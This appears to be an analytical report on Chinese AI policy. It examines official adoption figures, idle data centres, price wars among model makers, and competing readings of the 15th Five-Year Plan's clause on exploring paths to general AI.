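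In November the NDRC said it would begin with particular tasks, especially those that are dangerous, dirty, tiring or difficult, such as mining, work at height and disaster relief. It will use the pilot bases to solve problems common to a whole industry, and will write guidance on classifying uses of AI, Yicai reports. Starting with dangerous work makes political sense, because few people will object to robots taking over those jobs.

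### What the adoption figures count

Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, said in July 2026 that AI's overall penetration rate in key industries had passed 80 per cent. State media were still repeating the figure in December. It suggests that the State Council reached its 2027 target of 70 per cent a year early, but other official figures from 2026 are much lower.

| Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
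| Over 80% | AI "penetration" in key industries |
| 34.2% | Use of AI in key tasks at larger manufacturers, first half of the year |
| Over 30% | Larger manufacturers that use AI, end of September |
| 10.6% | Larger manufacturers that use large models to change how they work |
| Over 70% | Business tasks that include AI in the highest grade of smart factory |
| Nearly half | AI+ uses still at the pilot stage |
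| Over 700 million | People who use generative AI |

The manufacturing figures and the number of users come from Economic Daily. In a passage on Wei's remarks about the MIIT list, Yicai reported that nearly half of AI+ uses were still pilots, but it did not specify which uses the statisticians counted.

The 80 per cent and the "nearly half" are compatible because they have different denominators. Suppose an industry has ten companies, each with 50 tasks that AI might do. Eight of the companies use AI for four tasks each, and half of those uses are pilots. Penetration is 80 per cent if officials count companies with any AI. Yet the industry uses AI for only 32 of its 500 tasks, or 6.4 per cent, and has moved past the pilot stage in 16 of them, or 3.2 per cent.

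At a warehouse in Tianjin, robots did almost a quarter of the picking during the "Double 11" online shopping festival in November, Economic Information Daily reports. People presumably did most of the rest. The operator also uses AI in customer service and planning, so it would count as an adopter under almost any definition, even though the robots handled only part of the picking.

The 80 per cent figure is harder to reconcile with the 30 per cent for manufacturers, because manufacturing must be among China's key industries and both figures appear to concern organisations. The NDRC may have averaged over a group in which banks, telecoms and internet companies make up a large share. It may have surveyed only leading firms, or counted a whole branch of industry as using AI if anyone in it did. It has published no definition that would show which explanation is right, so the 80 per cent figure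 is of little use for measuring progress.

The wording does not help much either. The NDRC's figure is a 渗透率, while the State Council's AI+ targets are for the 普及率 (penetration rate). The government's 5G plan uses 渗透率 for companies and 普及率 for people, but Economic Daily uses 普及率 for its AI figures on manufacturers. Officials seem to treat the two words as near-synonyms when they discuss AI.

Seven hundred million people in China use AI, about half the population, up from almost none before ChatGPT. If the 2027 target refers to people, China would need almost 300 million more users within about a year and a half of that count. If it refers to devices, the target would be easier to reach, since 朱 and 张 report that Wang expects AI phones and computers to outsell ordinary ones for the first time in 2026.

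The 10.6 per cent is the most informative of the business figures because it separates large models from older kinds of AI, such as the camera systems that factories used to find defects well before ChatGPT. About a third of manufacturers that use AI have therefore adopted large models, the technology that prompted most of the recent policy. These manufacturers all exceed an official size threshold, so the share is probably lower among China's many small workshops.

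Surveys from outside the Chinese government are scarcer, and their results also differ. In 2024 Coleman Parkes, a research company, surveyed 1,600 decision-makers around the world for the software firm SAS. Eighty-three per cent of the Chinese respondents said their organisations used generative AI, against 65 per cent of the Americans, but only 19 per cent of the Chinese said their organisations had fully implemented it, against 24 per cent of the Americans. The survey is old by the standards of AI and relied on managers' own accounts, but it shows the same pattern as the official Chinese figures, with many organisations trying AI and far fewer building it into their work.

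Adoption figures are much lower when the survey question is clear. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they have used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks, and just under 10 per cent said yes in August 2025. That sample includes very small businesses, so comparing the result with China's 30 per cent would not show that China was ahead. An equivalent Chinese survey, with its question and sample published, would be more informative than another announcement about key industries.

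China's low cloud utilisation rate, about 28 per cent against roughly 60 per cent in the United States, is an indirect check on the adoption figures. A company that rents computing power can try a model for a small fee, get new versions automatically and stop if the model doesn't help. One that relies on its own servers has to buy hardware and find people to run it. Low cloud use makes it harder for AI to spread, particularly among small firms. The rate is only a rough guide to AI adoption, though, because companies can run AI on their own servers and cloud customers may be using the cloud for other purposes.

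In response, MIIT's manufacturing plan calls for pilot programmes in cloud computing for AI, but it also promotes "all-in-one machines", servers sold with a Chinese model already installed. These suit a steelworks or a hospital that won't let its data leave the building. They also tie customers to a model that may soon be out of date, and their scarce chips sit idle when the customer isn't using them.

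### Can China spread AI widely?

Sceptics have long argued that China is worse at spreading technology than at inventing it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding made the best-known case in a 2023 article on China's "diffusion deficit" and in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, changes the balance of power through decades of adoption across many industries, so the country that invents it first may gain little. Widespread adoption depends heavily on a broad supply of engineers with ordinary competence in the technology, and on close links between universities and industry. Ding finds China much weaker on such measures than on research papers or leading companies, and warns that observers who look only at the leading firms will overrate it, as many once overrated the Soviet Union.

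In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China, treats the 70 and 90 per cent targets as signals to officials and companies about where to direct their efforts. She doubts that rigid government agencies and state-owned firms will adapt well. Local governments are joining in although they are short of money, and many Chinese AI companies struggle to make a profit. She would judge the policy by whether it raises productivity, for example output per worker in each industry, and much less by the number of robots installed.

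The October documents give this criticism some official support. The leadership chose productivity as the core test, and MIIT's research institute accepts that many projects get stuck at the pilot stage. Yang adds that in the short term AI's contribution to growth will depend on investment in computing infrastructure. If so, building data centres could raise China's growth figures for several years before most of the companies meant to benefit from AI have changed how they work.

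Chinese analysts reply that the country's economy is unusually well suited to spreading AI. Li Shupin of a research institute under MIIT told Economic Daily that China's complete industrial system gives it the largest testing ground, its huge market the fastest feedback, and its variety of possible uses the widest range of demand. Li considers the United States strong in original research but too dependent on a few companies, with the benefits going mainly to software and services. An Yun, of another Chinese institute, is more cautious, saying that having many uses for AI does not guarantee better innovation because companies still have to feed what they learn back into research and spread the results.

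A better reply to Ding is that AI may need less of the infrastructure his theory emphasises. Factories needed engineers to electrify, but a clerk can use a chatbot by typing a question. Free Chinese models also keep costs down for small firms. Chinese consumers have adopted new technologies quickly before, including mobile payments and electric cars, and the 700 million users of generative AI fit that pattern.

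This reply works well for consumers and office work but is weaker for the factories that the leadership cares about most, where somebody has to connect a model to old machines, clean up the data and take responsibility for mistakes. Zhu Keli, the head of a Chinese economic institute, expects mining, energy, manufacturing and logistics to move first because their problems are clear and they can measure the gains. He wants schools, hospitals and government offices to move more slowly and avoid a rush that puts concepts ahead of results, according to Xinhua.

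The present evidence favours Ding and Arcesati on business use and the optimists on consumer use. Ministries have made a serious effort to carry out AI+. They have written the plans, opened the bases and begun to sort working uses from experiments, but adoption can still be slow. If Ding is right about skills, the measures most likely to speed it up are in the education plan, in which the Ministry of Education wants AI to become a basic course at universities and asks vocational colleges to update their traditional subjects. Most of the students who take those courses will start work well after the 2027 deadline.

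## Warnings against disorderly competition

In July 2025, at the Party's first Central Urban Work Conference in ten years, Xi Jinping complained to local officials that their new projects always involved the same few things: AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" he asked, in the translation given by Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025). He also criticised officials who invest recklessly and leave before the debts come to light, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*.

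Xi was talking about local government spending. In the text of the speech, which Qiushi (2026) published the following January, he tells cities to build on their own strengths and avoid "homogeneous competition".

The NDRC warned against disorderly competition in AI on 29 August 2025, three days after the State Council published its AI+ policy. "We will resolutely avoid disorderly competition or a 'follow-the-crowd' approach," NDRC official Zhang Kailin told reporters, according to Fortune. Disorderly competition (无序竞争) is the official phrase for wasteful rivalry, such as provinces copying one another's projects or firms selling below cost. Zhang wanted each region to start from its own resources and industries, and warned against "blind expansion", according to Nurmamat's *China doubles down on AI*. Zhang did not say which part of the AI industry had too much investment.

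At the same briefing, Zhang promised AI projects more money from the central budget, vouchers for computing power, and local government special bonds (Tan and Ouyang, 2025, *AI set for greater policy support*). Special bonds pay for a lot of local construction in China, so the NDRC was offering provinces more money for building while telling them not to overbuild.

### Involution and the campaign against it

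Chinese officials see disorderly competition in AI as a case of involution (内卷), in which firms spend more and cut prices but none of them gains. Suppose ten cities want the same server factory. One offers cheap land, another adds a tax break, and a third builds the factory hall at its own expense. The company builds the one factory it would have built anyway, and the winning city gives up much of what it hoped to earn. If the other nine cities then recruit rival companies on similar terms, China ends up with ten factories, too few customers and a price war.

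Something similar happened in electric vehicles, and the resulting overcapacity helped push down prices across the economy. On 1 July 2025 the Central Commission for Financial and Economic Affairs, a top Party body, promised to tackle "disorderly low-price competition" and retire outdated factories (Cheng, *Pricing law overhaul to ensure fair competition*, 2025). A month later the NDRC said it would curb wasteful investment and set common rules for how local governments recruit companies (Caixin, *China Acts to Stamp Out 'Involution' and Unfair Competition*, 2025). In October the NDRC and the market regulator promised more investigations of companies' costs (Bloomberg Government, *Chinese Regulators Unveil Measures to Rein in Price Wars*, 2025).

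AI has been a minor target of this campaign. In July 2026 the market regulator reviewed its work for the first half of the year, which included 16 special enforcement drives. It had fined seven online platforms a total of about 3.6 billion yuan for tolerating "ghost" takeaway outlets, and had stopped a freight app from using its algorithm to push down drivers' rates. None of the cases that Economic Information Daily listed from the review involved an AI model.

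### Why provinces copy one another

Local officials want growth that their superiors can see. A data centre adds to investment figures as soon as construction starts, but nobody learns whether customers want it until later, when the official who approved it may have moved on. According to *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, local governments judge these projects by money invested, number of server racks and theoretical computing speed. Companies care about the cost of an hour on a chip and how much of the rack space they can fill. A project can therefore do well by the government's measures and still lose money every year.

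Tax gives provinces another reason to want their own version of each industry, because much of the tax a company pays goes to the place where it produces or has its headquarters. The leadership acknowledges this in the 15th Five-Year Plan, whose official text in 全国人民代表大会常务委员会公报 (2026), the gazette of the legislature's standing committee, calls for changes to statistics, taxes and the assessment of officials. It also calls for a better division of benefits between headquarters and branches, and between the places that make goods and the places that buy them.

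Local governments also need to replace lost income from land. For years they raised money by selling land-use rights to property developers, a practice known as land finance, which Xi described in his July speech as hard to sustain. 郭 (2026) writes in *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* that many localities still treat computing as real estate, putting up the building and then waiting for tenants.

Government guidance funds, which invest public money to draw in private investors, add to the pressure. Local governments have often used them to attract companies to their areas. In the plan, the leadership calls for closer planning of where these funds invest and regular assessment of the results.

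Beijing's own targets make the copying worse. In DigiChina's forum on the plan, Schaefer wrote that local governments raced to build data centres partly to meet regional digitalisation targets and national performance indicators, often regardless of whether the local grid could power them. Copying is probably also safer for officials' careers. A governor whose AI park fails can point to similar failures in other provinces, but would have no such excuse for ignoring AI during a boom.

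This makes it hard for any one province to act on Xi's question. A province that holds back gives up investment and tax revenue, and it can't make the others hold back too.

### Idle data centres

These incentives are clearest in computing. In 2022 Beijing launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a programme to build data centres in western regions with cheap energy to serve the richer east. Local governments saw a chance to attract investment. The Strategist reports that Shaanxi, which was not chosen as a hub, built 22 large data centres and three industrial parks in the hope of becoming one. Dong'e, a county in Shandong, planned a computing centre costing 1.5 billion yuan.

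Reuters (2025) reviewed procurement documents and found that state investment in such centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. Investors and local governments built them expecting state bodies to become customers. Eleven projects were cancelled in 2023, and more than 100 in the 18 months to July 2025. Four sources told Reuters that centres were using about 20 to 30 per cent of their capacity.

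Later Chinese figures are similar. China had more than 500 AI computing centres in use by June 2026 and nearly 400 more under construction or planned. In 2025 the country's AI chips could have supplied about 3.8 billion card-hours, each equal to one chip working for an hour. Customers used 1.4 billion, or 36.8 per cent, according to CAICT, the research institute under MIIT. A research institute at the server maker Inspur put average use at about 30 per cent.

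Zhang Jin of Tencent Cloud also arrived at 30 per cent, and explained the figure with a formula that 科技四少 (2026), in *警惕算力泡沫*, reports:

useful computing power = rated power × efficiency × load

Efficiency is how fast a working chip runs compared with its rated speed, and Zhang puts the average at 0.6. Load, the share of capacity in use, averages 0.5. Multiplying the two gives 0.3.

By Zhang's averages, half of computing capacity is idle, and a further 20 per cent is lost because working chips run below their rated speed, which happens to some extent even in well-run clusters. 科技四少 therefore overstates the problem in concluding that 70 yuan of every 100 spent on computing pays for idle capacity. Guancha (2026) points out in *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* that "utilisation" can also mean several other things. Some operators report how much rack space holds equipment, and others report how much of their computing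 power earns money. The published percentages all indicate that a lot of capacity is going to waste, but they are too inconsistent to show a trend.

Some of China's AI computing capacity is in the wrong regions. 郭 compares each region's share of that capacity in June 2026 with a market estimate of the region's share of demand.

| Region | Share of capacity | Share of demand |
|---|---|---|
| East | 55.9% | 74% |
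| Centre | 10.6% | 12% |
| West | 32.6% | 11% |
| North-east | 0.9% | 3% |

The west's share of capacity is almost three times its share of demand. The programme was meant to fix this by sending eastern work west, but signals from some inland sites take 100 milliseconds to reach Shanghai, which is too slow for a self-driving car. The delay should matter much less for training a model or answering a chatbot user, so distance can't fully explain the mismatch.

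The choice of chips and the quality of management matter at least as much. Centres with Nvidia or Huawei Ascend chips have more customers than they can serve, 郭 writes, while most of those with lesser brands stand idle. The best medium-sized centres, with around a thousand chips, use 60 to 85 per cent of their capacity, but most state-owned or western centres of that size use 25 to 45 per cent. Economic Daily describes one project whose utilisation stayed low for a long time because its staff did not know the underlying software well. Utilisation rose above 80 per cent after the supplier's engineers moved in and tuned the system.

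Meanwhile, good computing power is scarce. Economic Daily reports that a leading model company stopped taking new subscribers because it was near capacity. Alibaba's chief executive says that almost no card in the company's cloud is idle. Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia with cheap power and a short connection to Beijing, has attracted several big technology companies. So building data centres in poorer regions is not a problem in itself, as long as there is demand for them.

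Beijing has tried to stop the weakest projects. In 2025 the NDRC tightened its checks on new data centres and banned local governments from taking part in small ones. Reuters reported that it also planned to require proof of a buyer and a minimum rate of use. The government also wants to send work to idle centres through the national computing network. Trivium China's *Keeping up with the provinces* (2026) describes rumours in July 2026 of new guidance that would bar local governments from projects below 300 million yuan and require approval for larger ones. If the rumours are right, the first ban may not have worked well.

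### Robots and price wars

The same has happened with humanoid robots. In November 2025 the NDRC's spokesperson, Li Chao, warned of the risk of a bubble in the industry. China already had more than 150 makers, many with very similar products. But the leadership then listed robots, particularly humanoids, among the strategic industries in its five-year plan, and 27 of the 31 provinces named robotics in theirs.

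Model makers also compete on price. In May 2024 DeepSeek released an unusually cheap model, and within weeks Alibaba had cut some of its prices by up to 97 per cent and Baidu had made two models free. One technology executive called the contest "a war of a hundred models", according to Reuters' *China backseat driving risks sending AI off course*.

The government's main legal response to price wars is an amendment to the Pricing Law. Under the public draft of July 2025, companies could not sell below cost to drive out competitors or monopolise a market, but they could discount seasonal or overstocked goods, according to The Standard's *China releases draft law amendment to help curb price wars*. The drafters extended the law to services and online platforms, so it could cover access to AI models. On 16 October 2026 the State Council approved a draft in principle and sent it to the legislature's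 standing committee, Xinhua reports. The market regulator is preparing a separate rule on dumping and wants industry associations to set standards for calculating costs, according to National Business Daily.

Officials say they have nothing against low prices as such. In a November commentary, Economic Daily wrote that price cuts from better technology are a sign of a healthy market, and that the target is companies that ignore their costs to push rivals out. DeepSeek, whose low prices owed a lot to efficient engineering, should be safe under that test.

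Applying it to AI will be difficult, because most of a model's cost can come before the first sale. Suppose a company spends 100 million yuan on training a model, and then 1 yuan for every million tokens (small pieces of text) the model processes. If it charges 2 yuan per million, it covers its running costs from the first day, but recovers the cost of training only after selling 100 trillion tokens. Chinese users went through more than 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, so a popular model could reach that total fairly soon, while an unpopular one never would. The regulator would have to decide whether to count training as a cost, and over how many sales to spread it.

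Free models are even harder to judge. Any free service is priced below cost, so the regulator would have to rely on the company's purpose. A large platform that gives away its chatbot to drive out smaller rivals fits the draft's description much better than a start-up that publishes a model to get noticed.

### Three meanings of "orderly"

Chinese officials use "orderly" and "disorderly" for at least three different concerns about AI.

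| Concern | Official wording | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate investment | "Orderly construction" of computing facilities (five-year plan) | The NDRC reviews projects and limits local building |
| Unfair pricing | "Disorderly low-price competition" (State Council, October 2026) | The market regulator investigates costs and punishes dumping |
| Safety and political control | "Healthy and orderly" development (Xi, April 2025) | Regulators require companies to register algorithms and assess their safety |

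The five-year plan mostly separates the first and third of these meanings. The chapter on computing, algorithms and data calls for "orderly construction", and the chapters on investment and the national market deal with waste and local subsidies. The chapter titled "healthy and orderly" covers data rights, AI regulation and international cooperation, and calls for risk monitoring and action against deepfakes. The warnings about waste don't suggest that Beijing wants AI to advance more slowly, though a reader who confuses these meanings might think so.

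When Zhang spoke in August 2025, another NDRC official, Huo Fupeng, called the next one to two years a "critical window" for putting AI to use and wanted all of society to mobilise resources, according to Xinhua's *China aims for AI application breakthroughs in key sectors in next 2 years* (2025). In the plan, the leadership calls for orderly construction but also gives instructions to study building very large computing clusters, speed up breakthroughs in basic theory and explore paths to general AI. The State Council meeting that approved the pricing amendment also called for more work on AI technology and algorithms.

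The NDRC expects about 4 trillion yuan of new investment in the computing network between 2026 and 2030, and says the first cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made chips is already in use, according to Wallstreetcn's *Insights into China's AI Development from Three Consecutive NDRC Press Conferences* (2026). In July 2026, the NDRC also promised more support for basic research, according to China Daily's *AI Trumpeted as Powerhouse of China's Economic Development* (2026).

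Cutting waste could even help the frontier laboratories, since DeepSeek and Alibaba can't use chips that go to county governments. The gain would probably be small, because the idle centres tend to have the chips that those companies want least.

### What the provinces did next

All 31 provincial-level governments published five-year plans in June 2026, and all named AI as a priority industry, according to Trivium China. Thirty named the "low-altitude economy" of drones and small aircraft, and 28 named semiconductors. Trivium had not seen the provinces agree so closely in decades. If Xi wanted some provinces to leave AI to others, their plans do not reflect that.

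A more generous interpretation is that the State Council had ordered every province to put AI to use, so a plan without AI would have looked like disobedience. The provinces' proposals also differ. Guizhou is offering cheap computing, for example, and Inner Mongolia wants to lead in clean-energy computing. Cities seem to be more selective than provinces. 赛格大道 cites a count in which 119 of 293 prefecture-level cities named AI in their plans, while 257 named the low-altitude economy.

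That defence works for using AI, which every province can reasonably do, but less well for building an AI industry, which is what Xi asked about. Beijing's messages were also hard to reconcile, since it warned provinces once about copying but told them many times to promote AI.

The campaign has had more effect on how provinces compete. Trivium reports a hard clampdown on the subsidies and tax breaks that local governments use to attract companies. Provinces now offer cheap renewable electricity, places to test products, and buyers in the state sector instead. In the five-year plan, the leadership wants a national list of the incentives that local governments may and may not offer, and an end to building too far ahead of demand. These measures address the causes more directly than a speech can, although cheap power, like a tax break, can still draw a company to the wrong place.

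It is too early to tell whether fewer data centres will stand idle. The 36.8 per cent figure is for 2025, before most of the new rules could have had much effect, and the centres already under construction will add capacity for some time. Economic Daily recommends requiring a purchase agreement before work starts on a new centre, and subsidising users instead of builders. The second seems particularly good, because a user has to want the computing power before the government pays for any of it.

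### Could planning stifle the next DeepSeek?

The Reuters commentary accepts that Beijing has a reason to intervene but doubts that it will intervene well. The government spent billions of dollars on chosen chip companies, and several failed, including Wuhan Hongxin. DeepSeek was not one of the government's favoured companies, and Reuters argues that too much planning would squeeze private companies like it.

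At the August 2025 briefing, the NDRC promised more support for private companies and said it wanted more "dark horses", which Fortune took as a probable reference to DeepSeek. Supporting such companies is compatible with curbing disorderly competition as long as officials restrict only local governments' building projects. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and did not need a county computing centre, so the 2025 limits on data centres would not have stopped it.

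The danger would be greater if the NDRC also tried to curb duplication among AI laboratories. In 2023 a planner could easily have judged DeepSeek redundant, since it was a small company training a language model when dozens of others were doing the same. Nobody knew then which of them would succeed, and having many attempts made it more likely that one would. The rest of the industry learns much less from an empty data centre in a remote county than from a laboratory's attempt to train a model.

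Some official language leaves room for wider intervention. At the August briefing the NDRC also spoke of an "orderly flow" of talent and capital, which could mean anything from giving investors better information to telling them which companies to avoid. Reports that provincial authorities screened DeepSeek's potential investors suggest that the latter is a real possibility. So far, though, the restrictions officials have announced against disorderly competition apply to local building, subsidies and pricing, and none limits how many companies may train large models.

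## The 15th Five-Year Plan and its clause on general AI

China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan on 12 March 2026, after the Party's Central Committee had contributed to and endorsed it. The plan runs to 2030 and guides other national policies on the economy, industry and science, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). The leadership uses half a sentence of it to tell officials to explore development paths for 通用人工智能, a term that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. Some readers took this as a declaration that China is pursuing AGI, and others as a courtesy to researchers. Most of the plan's AI content concerns using AI, supplying it with chips and data, and regulating it.

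### How far the plan moved from its predecessor

Chorzempa, writing in DigiChina's forum, counted 52 mentions of AI in the 15th Five-Year Plan, compared with six in the 14th plan of 2021. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), published by AI Safety in China, counts only 30, probably because it leaves out the boxes that list projects alongside the main text. In the draft that went to the legislature, *15th Five Year Plan Draft NON FINAL* (2026), the Chinese term for AI appears 20 times in the boxes on frontier science and AI+ alone.

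AI Safety in China writes that the leadership treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research in the 14th plan, while the new plan is built around productive use. Triolo goes further in the forum and describes AI as the organising logic of a broad industrial transformation. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* also finds that Beijing prioritises wide deployment rather than focusing only on the frontier.

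The tone is also more confident. Meicen Sun, a researcher quoted in MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), recalls that five years earlier Chinese science policymakers still saw themselves as catching up with the United States. The German Marshall Fund describes a similar change in diplomacy. In the 2016 plan, the leadership wanted to "participate in" global economic governance. In 2021 it wanted to participate actively, and now it wants to lead.

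### Models, data and jobs

The plan's main instructions on AI technology are in the chapter on computing power, algorithms and data. The leadership wants faster breakthroughs in basic theory, better model architectures and more efficient ways to train and run models. It also wants models, chips, cloud services and applications to develop together, which the plan shortens to 模芯云用.

Coordination matters because a model written for Nvidia's chips needs a lot of work to run well on Chinese ones. Charles Sun, a fellow at Yale, gives two examples in DigiChina's forum. Zhipu AI, a Chinese model developer, adapted its models to Huawei and Cambricon chips before the plan was final, because large public-sector contracts in effect require this. Alibaba's cloud business has shipped hundreds of thousands of its own chips and runs clusters of domestic chips for more than 400 clients.

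The leadership wants general-purpose large models and specialised industry models to advance in parallel. AI Safety in China takes this as further evidence that Beijing is not relying entirely on scaling, which means improving large models by training bigger ones with more data and compute. That may be right, but the instruction is weak evidence for it. Companies often make industry models by adapting general ones, so progress on general models can help both.

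Four technologies get specific encouragement:

- multimodal AI, which handles images and sound as well as text;
- agents;
- embodied AI, which controls robots and other machines;
- swarm intelligence, in which many separate systems work together.

Trivium China was struck by how quickly agents had entered the plan, only months after they became popular, though the State Council had already set adoption targets covering them in August 2025. Triolo notes that embodied AI now ranks with quantum technology and nuclear fusion among the industries of the future. The leadership wants to use it in dangerous jobs and jobs that employers struggle to fill.

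On data, the leadership orders the creation of high-quality datasets for energy, transport, manufacturing, education, health and finance, and a system for the "reasonable use" of training data. Trivium China considers this important because the Chinese state holds an enormous store of data that private companies cannot easily reach. Developers who gained access could have an advantage over foreign rivals. The difficulty will be deciding who gets it. In the forum, Murphy asks who will get the scientific data that the plan promises to share from state-funded projects, and finds no answer in the text.

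Several chapters of the plan address employment. According to AI Safety in China, officials have to monitor AI's effect on the labour market, help companies keep workers, retrain people and help those who lose their jobs. The leadership is also counting on AI to create jobs. A separate policy on AI and employment was already being prepared when the plan came out.

### Risk monitoring and emergency response

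The safety measures are mostly in a chapter on building a "healthy and orderly" environment for digital development. The leadership wants to strengthen the systems under which companies register algorithms, disclose information about them and assess their security. It wants rules on who owns what AI produces and on who is liable among developers, operators and users. It also wants officials to manage AI's risks throughout its life cycle through monitoring, early warning and emergency response, all of which Xi had asked for in April 2025.

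AI Safety in China describes the 15th plan as the first five-year plan to mention AI safety, although it adds that the 14th briefly mentioned innovation in safety technology. The 15th plan goes into more detail than earlier plans. In the box on frontier science, the leadership also asks for research on safety technology and on algorithms whose decisions people can explain.

The chapter names only data abuse, deepfakes and privacy leaks as dangers. AI Safety in China defends the general wording as sensible for a document that has to last five years, but agencies need to know what they are monitoring. A system for catching deepfakes would scan what people post online, while one for catching dangerous abilities would test models before release. The leadership also orders a system for evaluating what models can do, which could be used to catch dangerous abilities or simply to help buyers compare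 products.

In a separate chapter on new industries, including embodied AI, the leadership endorses two styles of regulation. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, explains them in DigiChina's forum. Under "sandbox" regulation, officials let companies try a technology within set limits, as Chinese cities have done with driverless taxis. Under "trigger-based" regulation, officials let a technology develop and step in quickly once a concrete risk appears. The trigger approach suits harms that people notice early and can undo, but it would be a poor defence against an irreversible accident.

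### The clause, word by word

The clause reads 探索通用人工智能发展路径. It follows the encouragement of multimodal AI, agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence in the same sentence. The draft and the final text from Xinhua's Chinese service (新华社) have identical wording, so the legislature's review did not change the clause. The English versions differ more than expected for such a short phrase.

| Translator | English version |
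|---|---|
| Trivium China | "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" |
| AI Safety in China | "exploring pathways towards AGI development" |
| Costigan, in DigiChina's forum | "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI" |
| EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, from a project on Chinese legal reform | "actively exploring pathways towards general AI" |

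"Actively" has no equivalent in the Chinese and makes the instruction sound more urgent than it is. "Towards" is also an interpretation, because it makes general AI a goal, whereas the Chinese could refer more loosely to how the field should develop.

"Explore" (探索) is the plan's usual verb for ideas that officials should try without promising a result, such as spring and autumn school holidays, computing facilities offshore, and rules on who owns AI output. The plan uses firmer language for policies the leadership has settled on. Officials have to "fully implement" AI+, speed up breakthroughs in basic AI theory, and "seize the commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications.

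The drafters could have called for general AI as directly as the leadership tells scientists to develop a fault-tolerant quantum computer. Nobody can guarantee that either will be achieved, so uncertainty alone doesn't explain why the clause says "explore".

Some readers give the plural "paths" too much weight. Chinese nouns usually don't show number, so 路径 could be one path or several, and every translator in the table chose the plural. Costigan infers from "pathways" that general AI is a longer-term goal, and AI Safety in China infers a lack of confidence in any single route. The second inference is still sound, because the same sentence covers four different technologies and the plan elsewhere includes work on new architectures and brain-inspired systems.

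The clause comes at the end of its sentence, after a list, but this position tells us little about its priority. The clause could be an afterthought, or the agents and robots in the list could be meant as possible routes to general AI. The second interpretation seems more likely because Beijing's city government had used almost the same phrase in its May 2023 measures. Those measures proposed "exploring new paths" to general AI (通用人工智能) through embodied and brain-inspired systems, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*.

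The plan uses a stronger phrase in its box on frontier science. There, in EUCLERA's translation, the leadership wants researchers to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system" (the verb is 构建). The phrase comes at the end of an item on brain science, after treatments for brain disease, and the item on AI in the same box doesn't mention general intelligence. The phrase could describe anything from a humanlike mind to a computer that borrows some features of the brain and can do several tasks. Still, it makes it harder to argue that the leadership will go no further than exploring.

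### AGI or general-purpose AI?

Costigan argues that 通用人工智能 means "general-purpose" AI, a tool that is general in what people can use it for, whereas American definitions of AGI usually emphasise humanlike intelligence. If Costigan is right, much of the excitement over the clause comes from a mistranslation.

The term's history supports both sides. The State Council's 2017 AI plan included it in a phrase that the Jamestown Foundation translates as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". The foundation treats this as proof that general AI was a core research target from the start. But listing a topic in mathematical theory is very different from setting a goal of building AGI, and the foundation writes later in the same article that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the term by name.

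By 2020 some state-backed researchers were clearly using 通用人工智能 ("general artificial intelligence") to mean something close to AGI. That year Beijing's city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which uses the term in its Chinese name. Its task is to create "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of humans.

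The Politburo called for attention to 通用人工智能 on 28 April 2023 without defining the term. (AI Safety in China places the mention at a study session, but the Politburo's two study sessions on AI were in 2018 and 2025.) The meeting came five months after the release of ChatGPT, and most members probably had large models of that kind in mind. Beijing's measures of the following month applied the term to compute and data for existing large models and to uses in medicine and finance, but also to the search for new paths beyond those models.

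The best evidence for what the 2026 clause means is the next sentence, which refers to 通用大模型, "general-purpose large models", which Chinese companies already sell. The drafters evidently had a separate term for today's general-purpose AI, and there would be little point in exploring paths to something the country already has. In this passage, 通用人工智能 most likely refers to a more general kind of AI that does not exist yet. That is closer to AGI than to Costigan's version. But the plan does not define the term, so it does not show that the leaders expect machines to match people at most intellectual tasks. "General AI" is probably the safest translation.

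### Four readings of the clause

Trivium China called the clause the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. Taken literally, this overlooks the 2017 plan, which included general AI as a topic in mathematics. The new clause still arguably raises general AI's status, because a five-year plan ranks above a State Council plan on one subject, and officials are now meant to look for ways to develop general AI. Trivium suggests the verb is cautious because Beijing may doubt that scaling is the only route to more general AI, or may not want to tie national strategy to a concept that experts still dispute.

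AI Safety in China takes the clause to mean that the government is open to several technical routes to general AI, has no near-term timeline for it, and is still focused on nearer-term applications. It considers the clause the most novel addition to the plan's AI content but finds no sharp break with the policies of the previous two years.

Costigan sees general AI as a worthwhile pursuit for researchers, but not one on which the state has staked its future. Part of the case is that the annual government work report, which Premier Li delivered at the same legislative session, omits the term. The report covers agents, open-source communities and, for the first time, improving AI governance. A summary in the trade newspaper 中国电子报 (2026) also lists smart devices, commercial use at scale and new businesses built around AI. Costigan concludes that general AI is important enough for the five-year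 plan but not urgent enough for the one-year plan. A work report lists a single year's tasks, so it could omit long-range research that the leadership cares about. But leaders who expected general AI within a year or two would have had good reason to include it.

Readers on the web forum LessWrong were more alarmed. The title of their thread, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, overstates the clause, which is an instruction to explore. The poster who started the thread still thought the drafters probably did not understand AGI, because they gave so little space to what the poster considered the most important invention in history. When a commenter raised the 2017 plan and the "general-purpose" translation, the poster conceded that this changed things. The poster later replied that a five-year plan differs from the 2017 document because it usually affects the promotion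 of provincial leaders. The poster therefore expected the clause to commit state resources and more concrete policies to follow within months.

Costigan's conclusion fits the text best, even though "general-purpose" is probably the wrong translation. The clause permits laboratories and local governments to work on general AI and gives them language to quote when they apply for money, but the rest of the plan doesn't depend on it. The clause also gives governors no measurable result to show their superiors, as a new data centre or a higher adoption rate would. This weakens the argument about promotion, though that argument is still serious.

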